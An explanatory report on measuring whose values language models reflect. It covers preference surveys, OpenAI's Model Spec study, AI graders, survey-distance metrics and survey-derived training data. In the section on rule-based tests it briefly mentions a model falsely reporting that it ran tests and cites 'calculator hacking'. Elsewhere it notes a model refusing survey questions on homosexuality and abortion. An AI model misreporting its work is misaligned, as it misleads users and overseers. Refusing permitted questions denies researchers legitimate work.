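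People in five countries picked one of four answers to each prompt in the survey. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the overall pattern was much the same in all five. The researchers suspect the countries were similar because the prompts were everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast, rather than political questions. If so, including more countries in a similar study would add little variety on these dimensions, while leaving out religious people within each country would lose a great deal.

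The 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, and GPT-4o judged which values each answer expressed. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores. Results differed by language, and in Hindi some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. Approval measured in English may not hold for Hindi speakers, because they may be getting different answers.

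The 41% figure leaves out every case in which someone chose the default answer from Llama 3.3, one of Meta's models. That was the most common choice in some countries. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude it. The default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so counting it would have given one side two of the four options. But someone who liked the default most of the time could still count as unrepresented because of a few other choices. The 41% is evidence that the models cover a narrow range of values, but it does not measure the share of people whom chatbots satisfy.

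#### How similar answers hide disagreement

Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling one or more models a few times. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that speaks of faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious participant can only pick the best-worded secular reply, and the dataset records it as their preference.

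In the study, sets of four ordinary answers contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, on average. A model that gave a traditional answer 4% of the time would produce about this result (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%). Suppose that 40% of the public would choose a traditional answer whenever they saw one. Traditional answers would then make up only 0.40 × 15%, or 6%, of all choices, even in a perfectly representative sample of a million people. An analyst could recover the true 40% by looking only at the sets that included a traditional answer, but would first have to identify those sets.

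More randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values. Using more models did not help much either. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used the prompts from PRISM but replaced the human participants with a GPT-4o judge that always picked the more traditional answer. They then trained Llama 3.3 on the judge's choices and measured how often its new answers were more traditional than its old ones, where 50% means no change.

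| Source of the candidate answers | Trained model more traditional than the original |
|---|---|
| One model, run several times | 50% |
| 21 models (PRISM's own answers) | 53% |
| One model, asked for answers with diverse values | 82% |

In the first two rows, training barely moved the model even though every choice favoured tradition. The judge agreed with human labels on only about 86% of test comparisons for this dimension, but the same judge produced all three results.

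#### Negatively correlated sampling

The last row uses negatively correlated sampling. The model writes all the candidates at once, with an instruction to represent diverse values, so one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely. This raised the share of sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. In the invented example, traditional answers would win 24% of all choices instead of 6%.

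The method did not always work. Putting ten examples of survival-oriented choices in the prompt of a smaller Llama model, without retraining it, made its answers slightly less survival-oriented. A more general worry is that the range of views depends on the model writing the answers, which could include a view that almost nobody holds or omit one that was rare in its training data. In a pilot study, Zhang and colleagues asked roughly 200 people in each country to write the replies they would have liked. An evaluator could use such replies to check that the candidates cover what people want.

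OpenAI's study does fairly well on this question because it gave participants a real choice. A model wrote three of the four answers to reflect different realistic opinions about how to respond.

### What OpenAI's 80% measures

OpenAI reported that people "largely agree" with its Model Spec. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt without reviewing the Spec itself. OpenAI then gave the Spec to a version of GPT-5 Thinking, which it calls the Model Spec Ranker, and had it rank the same answers. On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. This figure compares people's rankings with one model's interpretation of the Spec, on prompts and answers that OpenAI had prepared, and doesn't measure how many people approve of the Spec or of ChatGPT's replies.

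Whether 80% is high depends on how well a random ranking and the best possible ranking would score. OpenAI refers to "pairwise preferences", which suggests that it counted agreement over pairs of answers. Four answers make six pairs, so 80% would mean agreeing on about five of the six, while a random ranking would agree on three on average. The best possible score depends on how often participants agreed with one another. If they split 80 to 20 on every pair, no single ranking could match their choices more than 80% of the time, and the ranker would have done as well as possible. If they were unanimous, the ranker would have differed from all of them on one pair in five. Reporting the rate of agreement between participants would show which case is closer to the truth.

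The ranker might agree with people because it has already learned what they like, rather than because the Spec describes their preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had learned from human preference data and that the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation. One way to check would be to have the same model rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If agreement fell only from 80% to 78%, the Spec would be contributing very little. OpenAI also recommends testing how the results vary with different models.

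The 80% average also combines topics with different results. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The gaps were mostly in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A company would most want to know what the public thinks about these topics, but the average is least informative about them.

OpenAI used two methods to draft changes to the Spec from the disagreements. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns in them and proposed new wording, and OpenAI tested whether that wording brought the ranker's choices closer to people's. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. The researcher caught things the automated method missed, such as participants' concern about indirect signs that a user was suicidal, but one person can't read the responses of a million participants.

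OpenAI's internal review then adopted some of the changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers considered risks that participants could not see in a single conversation, such as large-scale political manipulation, which is a fair reason not to follow a survey automatically. But OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so the study can't show that they approve of the revised Spec. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* makes a similar complaint about earlier projects, in which people supplied opinions but had no power over the final model.

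According to a follow-up by OpenAI, each participant rated six prepared criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and could also add their own, but nobody else saw the additions. If one participant wrote that a reply should mention local support groups, the data can't show whether the other 999 would have agreed.

### Disagreement behind an average

Two models can have the same average approval but spread it very differently across people. Suppose 100 people judge a chatbot's replies to ten questions, and 60 of them approve of each reply. If the same 60 people approve every time, the other 40 approve of none of the replies. If a different 60 approve each time, everyone could approve of six replies out of ten. Average approval is 60% in both cases, so researchers can tell them apart only if they record each person's choices across several questions, as PRISM and Community Alignment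 do.

Choosing one set of rules for everybody creates the same difficulty. In 2023 Anthropic ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public helped choose the written principles used to train a model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the resulting model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and presents this as a path towards more democratic alignment. But it also describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose apply even to users who rejected them. Any single default likewise applies to people who disagree with it. OpenAI accepts that no default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several.

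#### A test that four models passed and one passed in every group

The problem extends to the AI graders that now do much of the judging in evaluations. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can stand in for a human rater. It draws three people's ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures whether the three ratings still agree about as well. Agreement is scored 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. The model passes if the evidence shows that replacing a person increases disagreement by less than 10%.

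One of their datasets, DICES-350, contains ratings of how safe a chatbot's conversations are. The same 123 people rated every conversation, and they fall into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. When Omar and colleagues drew ratings from all 123 people, four of the 11 models passed: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. When they drew ratings from one group at a time, only Gemma passed in all 13. The other three failed on ratings from the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

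A pooled test favours the larger groups because they supply most of the ratings. In simulations with a large group and a small one, models that rated like the large group usually passed, while models that rated like the small group rarely passed when the large group dominated, even if those models were more consistent than the human raters.

The failures on the real data were narrow and may be partly due to chance. If results were independent across groups, a model with a 95% chance of passing in each group would pass in all 13 only about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). All three models failed in the same group, but this is weaker evidence than three independent failures would be, because each model was tested against the same 22 people.

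One reason to take the three models' failures among Latinx raters seriously is that the test is most informative for that group. Omar and colleagues advise against relying on the test when human agreement is below 0.2, since a model can then pass without matching any real consensus. Agreement was highest among Latinx raters, at 0.25, but it was below 0.2 in eight of the 13 groups, including white raters, at 0.14. Many of the passes in other groups are therefore weak evidence. A sensible next step would be to recruit more Latinx raters and run the test again.

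The result concerns the models as graders, so it doesn't show that Gemma's own replies are safer or that Latinx users like them more. But a company that used one of the other three models to grade safety could report a score that seems to reflect everyone's judgement even though it matches one group's less well.

### Papers that leave the population out

Many papers give readers too little information to answer the five questions. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 alignment papers and found that authors often leave unclear which population they mean, why they chose it and how far their claims extend beyond the data, though the review gives no percentage. They closely read all 66 papers on values, morals and culture, where authors had most reason to name a population, and a selection of the rest. All the papers are in English and from one research community, so other fields may do better or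 worse.

Some of the vagueness comes from reusing existing datasets. Dönmez and Falenska note that safety researchers often take their standards from these datasets without checking whether criteria from one population suit another. A team in Brazil might download a set of "harmful" prompts and use its labels without learning who decided what was harmful. The 75 papers in the review's largest category treat alignment as collecting and optimising preferences, and their data seldom record the values behind people's choices.

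Another review suggests that this gap is common. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. But people's preferences can differ from their values. For example, a tired mother might prefer the reply that lets her send her sick daughter to nursery, and still think that parents ought to keep sick children at home. A study that recorded only her choice between replies would have evidence of what she wanted that morning, but not of what she thinks parents ought to do.

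Dönmez and Falenska recommend that authors state whose judgements their data represent, how they handled disagreement and how widely they expect their results to apply. These statements would take a few sentences in most papers. They would not settle whose values a model should follow, as Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge, but readers could see what the authors had decided.

### Tests that claim no public support

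Many alignment evaluations don't collect the public's views and don't need to, because a developer can write down how a model should behave and test whether it does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes Model Spec Evals, a test that uses a small number of scenarios to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. The test measures whether OpenAI's models behave as the company intends, so a low score would be a useful warning even if nobody outside OpenAI had read the Spec.

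The same goes for tests of deception and cheating. An evaluator can establish from the record of a model's actions that it falsely reported running a program's tests. The false report misleads the user regardless of how many people would mind. Approval can also be the wrong standard. Parents might give higher ratings to a chatbot that always told them a rash was harmless, but that reassurance could delay treatment for a child with meningitis.

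OpenAI also argues that outsiders can see written rules and object to them. If the only instruction were to be "helpful and safe", people would have nothing specific to debate, and the model would decide the hard cases. The Spec separates hard rules, which users can't override, from defaults, which they can. Public opinion seems most relevant to the defaults, such as how blunt a reply should be. OpenAI said in its collective alignment study that it was less likely to adopt changes to the higher-ranking rules.

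These evaluations still make some claims about populations, including claims about inputs and language. A model that follows the rules in 95% of test scenarios may do so more or less often in real conversations, where the mix of requests is different. This is also true of tests for deception, as OpenAI's large underestimate of calculator hacking showed. If the scenarios are all in English, the result covers only English conversations, even when the rule is meant for everyone.

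There is also still a reference population, although it may be very small. Dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, and staff from across OpenAI approve the final version. The company considers public feedback but makes the decisions itself. A person or another model must then judge whether each reply follows the rules. Clear lies need little interpretation, but other cases need more. For example, a chatbot might tell a grieving father that he could not have known how ill his son was, when an attentive doctor might have noticed. Graders would disagree about whether that is deception or kindness, so an evaluator who reports a rate of deception should say who decided what counted as deception.

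A developer can report such a result without mentioning the public, by stating the inputs, their language, who wrote the rules and what graded the responses: "The model followed our rules in 95% of 600 English scenarios written by our staff, according to an AI grader whose decisions our staff checked." If the developer also says that the model behaves as people want, it is making a claim about a much larger population and needs evidence from those people.

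## Comparing a model's answers with opinion surveys

A developer who wants evidence about people's views can recruit participants, as OpenAI and Zhang and colleagues did, or use answers that survey organisations have already collected. To use existing answers, researchers ask a model the survey's multiple-choice questions and measure how far its answers are from the public's. This is cheap and can cover dozens of countries. But a model can score well without reflecting the people in the survey, and its survey answers may not predict what it tells users.

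### From a survey question to a distance

People's answers to a survey question are spread across the options. To get a spread from a model to compare with this, researchers either ask the question many times and count the answers, or read off the probability the model gives to each option.

A common way to compare the two distributions is the earth mover's distance, also called the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is pictured as piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other. For a survey question about whether parents should keep a child with a mild rash at home, it would measure how far the model's distribution of answers is from the respondents' distribution.

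| | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree | Strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0% |
| Public, running total | 30% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 10% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Gap between running totals | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points | 0 |

The gaps add up to 40 points, so the model's answers would have to move an average of 0.4 steps to match the public's. An answer can move at most three steps, so dividing 0.4 by 3 gives a distance of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers often subtract this distance from 1 and report the result as a similarity, which here is 0.87.

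If the options are numbered from 1 to 4, both the public and the model average 2.1. Comparing averages would therefore show a perfect match, even though a tenth of the public strongly disagrees and the model never does.

The earth mover's distance also accounts for the order of the options. If everyone strongly agreed, a model that always answered "agree" would be 0.33 away, and one that always answered "strongly disagree" would be 1 away. Some other measures would give both models the same score.

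### The first comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used this distance in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* to compare nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with US adults. They took 1,498 questions from Pew polls and calculated separate results for 60 demographic groups. Every group was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

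OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closest to those of liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. All nine models were a poor match for people aged 65 and over. One model, text-davinci-003, typically gave a single option more than 99% of the probability, so it left out most of the disagreement within any group. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly. Santurkar and colleagues described their dataset as a probe rather than a benchmark, because an exact match with public opinion may not be desirable.

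*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The one model tested, from Anthropic, gave answers closest to those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

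They also asked the model how a Russian would answer. On sex between unmarried adults, the probability it gave to "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, but only about 31% of Russians chose that answer. The model had moved towards a stereotype of Russian opinion. Asking the questions in Russian did not bring its answers closer to Russians' either. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that changing the language could improve the match significantly, so the Russian-language result may not hold for other models.

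The models in both studies are long out of date, but researchers still use the questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), for example, tests its methods on 2,088 questions from GlobalOpinionQA.

### Right on average, wrong about the groups

Both early studies scored each question separately and then averaged the scores. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that do well on separate questions also reproduce which views tend to occur together. In a survey, for instance, groups that care more about family may also care more about respect for authority.

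One study compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3 Mini, represent ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. The first method named the group in the prompt. The second used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each trained on Reddit posts from a single group. For each group, both methods produced 500 answers to each of 193 World Values Survey questions.

On individual questions, OpinionGPT came closer to the survey for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then calculated each group's average answer to each question and measured how strongly each pair of questions correlated across the groups. The table shows how well these correlations matched the survey's, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers left out questions whose answers have no natural order.

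| | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionGPT | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Group named in the prompt | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| One half of the survey's respondents against the other | 0.999 | 0.997 |

OpinionGPT matched people's answers to separate questions better than naming the group did, but it was worse at matching the pattern across questions. Both methods did far worse than a second sample of people would. Within groups, naming the group made the answers too uniform, while OpinionGPT's answers were often more varied than people's. These results come from only one small model. They are also based on averages for ten overlapping groups, so they don't show which views go together in an individual.

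Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, came closer to testing individuals. He asked a model 143 questions in a single conversation, repeated this many times, and treated each conversation as one respondent. In the best setup, the average answers of Mistral, one of four small models, differed from Americans' about as much as one Western country's differ from another's. But the correlations between its answers were at a distance of 1.62 from Americans', while the largest distance between any two countries he compared was 0.95. The model's correlations were also stronger than people's, as if each simulated respondent held to a rigid ideology.

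#### Three parts of a match

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, separate three things that a single score can hide. Accuracy is the average similarity between the model's answers for a group and that group's real answers. Adaptability compares how much groups differ from one another in the model and in the survey. Structure is a rank correlation that shows whether the same pairs of groups are close together or far apart in both.

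Suppose a survey asks three age groups of equal size a yes-or-no question, and two models try to answer for each group. The percentages are the share answering yes.

| | Under 35 | 35–64 | 65 and over | Overall | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 20% | 30% | 70% | 40% | | | |
| Model X | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.80 | 0 | No differences to compare |
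| Model Y | 30% | 70% | 20% | 40% | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |

Both models get the overall figure exactly right. Model X gives every group the same answer, while model Y's answers differ between groups by the right amount but assign the differences to the wrong groups. The Population Fidelity Score is the cube root of the product of its three parts, so both models score 0 because each has at least one part equal to 0.

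The study used four World Values Survey questions, on happiness, politics, religious attendance and trust. It divided respondents from five countries into up to 687 narrow groups by characteristics such as age, education and marital status. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and six open models, which the researchers tested both as released and after extra training on German or Mexican survey answers. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of collecting answers, the median accuracy was 0.832 and the median structure was 0.060. Structure was the weakest part in 159 combinations.

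A baseline that gave every group the survey's overall distribution of answers did as well as or better than the models in 157 of the 164 combinations, so an accuracy of 0.832 is less impressive than it sounds. The extra training had a similar limitation. Training on Mexican answers brought the models' overall answers 0.038 closer to Mexico's, but their fidelity score within Mexico fell by 0.010.

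The structure result may be somewhat too harsh, because narrow groups can contain few respondents, so chance affects the survey's own pattern. The result matters most to researchers who want models to stand in for survey respondents. A chatbot seldom has information about a user's marital status, so its ability to imitate widowed Mexicans has little direct effect on the advice it gives them.

### Whether a survey represents the population it names

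These comparisons often treat a country's average answers as its culture. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) describes a dispute among social scientists over how much nationality drives differences in values. Some argue that values vary much more within countries than between them. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), people disagreed most about situations set in their own country, perhaps because they knew the exceptions. Models could pick the majority's answer without matching how divided people were.

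A model's answers can also match a country's by coincidence. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models appeared to match India best. The models tended towards a global average, and India happens to be close to it, so the match is not evidence that they could adapt to Indian culture.

Researchers may also ask models different questions from the ones people answered. Libovický replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life" so that models would refuse less often, but people may well answer the two versions differently. Durmus and colleagues had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, then asked native speakers to check the translations. Da Silva and colleagues used only English prompts, although their respondents came from several countries. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which used a Lithuanian workplace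 survey of 263 people, almost all tests of models as survey respondents use American or British questionnaires in English. A model that does well on them may simply have learned from text by people similar to the respondents.

A model tested in 2026 is also compared with opinions that are four to nine years old, because the latest World Values Survey data in these studies come from interviews held between 2017 and 2022. If a newer model matches the survey less well than an older one, this may be because the public's views have changed since the interviews.

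Opinion surveys also have gaps in coverage. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) required answers to ten questions and could cover only 88 countries, compared with 107 in an earlier study, mainly because data were missing for several European countries. Surveys of adults also leave out children, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. The public these surveys describe also differs from a chatbot's users.

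### Answers that change with the wording

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. Both changes altered the answers of all five models, even though they don't affect what a question means. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average shift was often larger than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the comparison, which was 0.114.

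Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models on ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a map of values. Its two dimensions are the ones Zhang and colleagues used. They varied the wording and tone of the prompt, repeated the same prompt, and calculated:

Noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

A ratio above 1 means that a single run can't reliably distinguish a model from the average of the others. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Changing the tone to friendly or combative moved one Mistral model by as much as 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved one Qwen model by only 0.1. Llama 3.1 8B had no position on the map because it refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion.

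The ratio is a flawed test of reliability because it can be high even when each model answers fairly steadily, if the models have similar values and the spread between them is therefore small. Nguyen and Ahmad's broader finding was more stable, since with neutral prompts every model they could place was on the self-expression side of the map. Santurkar and colleagues also found that their main results held when they changed the prompts and the order of the options. Surveys of models are therefore better evidence of a general leaning than of whether one model is closer to Sweden than to Canada.

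The way a model generates its answers also affects how closely they match a population's. In Libovický's study, Mistral's distance from Americans was 0.022 when it explained its reasoning and he sampled many varied answers. The distance rose to 0.188 when he made it choose the most probable next word each time. The largest distance between any two countries he compared was 0.069, between Germany and Iran. He recommends taking dozens of samples and reporting several measures.

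### Whether survey answers predict advice

Even a stable survey answer may not predict what a model tells a user. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of ranking the values of eight open models. One used standard values questionnaires. The other used the probability that each model gave to prepared replies to real requests for help or advice. Earlier research had linked each reply to particular values.

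The average rank correlation between two versions of the questionnaire was 0.74, but the correlation between the questionnaires and the replies was only about 0.3. Telling a model to answer as a member of a demographic group changed its questionnaire answers in realistic ways, but did not change its replies in the same ways. Song and colleagues think that questionnaires make it obvious which value a question is about, so models can give the socially desirable answer.

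*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with ten models and 3,000 situations from Reddit posts. The values a model reported in a questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.32 with the values behind its choices of action. But the correlation was only 0.41 for the 47 Americans who took the same tests, so their questionnaires weren't a very good guide to their choices either. Song and colleagues, however, found that people's questionnaires predicted which replies they identified with.

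Both studies used personal-values questionnaires rather than opinion polls, and neither observed free conversation. An evaluator who wants to know how a chatbot advises parents should therefore test its advice directly, even if its survey answers match parents' opinions.

### Matching a population or serving a user

On the rash question, 70% of people think the child should stay at home. A chatbot could match this split exactly by giving that advice to a random 70% of users and the opposite advice to the rest, but 42% of users would then get advice they disagreed with (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.70). If it always gave the majority's answer, the figure would fall to 30%, but the same people would disagree with the advice every time. A chatbot that asked about the nursery's rules and explained the risks might satisfy nearly everyone, but its reply would not fit any of the survey's options.

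A close match with the average person can also hide large differences between individuals. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the models' choices correlated at 0.99 with the average of the 47 participants. Correlations between pairs of participants ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, so the models' priorities must have been a poor fit for some of them.

Telling the model who the user is does not reliably solve this. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were. Without demographic information, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated raters. When the prompt described a rater's background, the ratings from models trained to follow instructions tended to move closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups. Each text had about six human ratings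 on average, so the comparison for any single text is rough, but the study covered more than 7,000 texts.

### Turning a survey into training data

Surveys can also supply material for training models. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) converts answers from the Integrated Values Survey into training data. That survey combines the World Values Survey with a European one and covers 92 countries. *PLURAL*'s first release represents 100 people from each of 20 countries, selected to match their country's mix of sex, age and education.

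They began with 59 groups of related questions and kept the 41 they judged to be about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. For each person and question group, a language model received the person's answers and demographic details. It generated five situations in which that person might ask an AI for advice, each with a reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would supposedly reject. A second step expanded the replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer.

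The conversion makes several assumptions:

- **A general opinion determines which advice someone wants.** A man who tells an interviewer that children should be obedient may still want gentle advice about his own daughter. The weak link that Huang and colleagues found between people's stated values and their choices is a reason for doubt.
- **People want a chatbot to take sides.** The prompt told the language model not to be neutral, so the data can't show that someone would have preferred a balanced reply.
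- **A language model can invent the situation fairly.** It knew each person's background and could fill in details from stereotypes. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this by hand and found that the data generally reflected the survey, with occasional irrelevant details.
- **English is good enough.** All the situations and replies are in English, whichever language the person spoke to the interviewer.
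- **One hundred people can represent a country.** The sample matches the population on three characteristics, but a percentage based on 100 people still has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

The conversion preserved much of the survey's information. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% of the time using the synthetic data, compared with 20% by chance. The classifier's accuracy also suggests that national differences in values are real, even if people differ more within countries than between them.

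Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of the five countries. They compared the results with cultural profiles from GLOBE, a different study that surveyed middle managers. The error was lower than the original model's by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). However, the five versions remained very similar to one another and kept only about 18% of the variation between the real country profiles.

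People in India, Brazil and Japan also compared the replies, and the probability that they would choose the trained model over the original was 66%. The researchers had selected prompts on which the two models differed most, so the advantage would probably be smaller in ordinary use. They also asked evaluators which reply was more typical of values in their country, not which one they would rather receive. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the probability was 57%, not significantly better than chance.

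PLURAL also keeps opinions that many developers would not want a chatbot to promote. If a respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women, the data contain advice arguing for that view. Agarwal and colleagues kept these answers deliberately and left others to decide how to handle them. If a developer removed them, the model would represent the survey less faithfully but might treat the women who use it more fairly.
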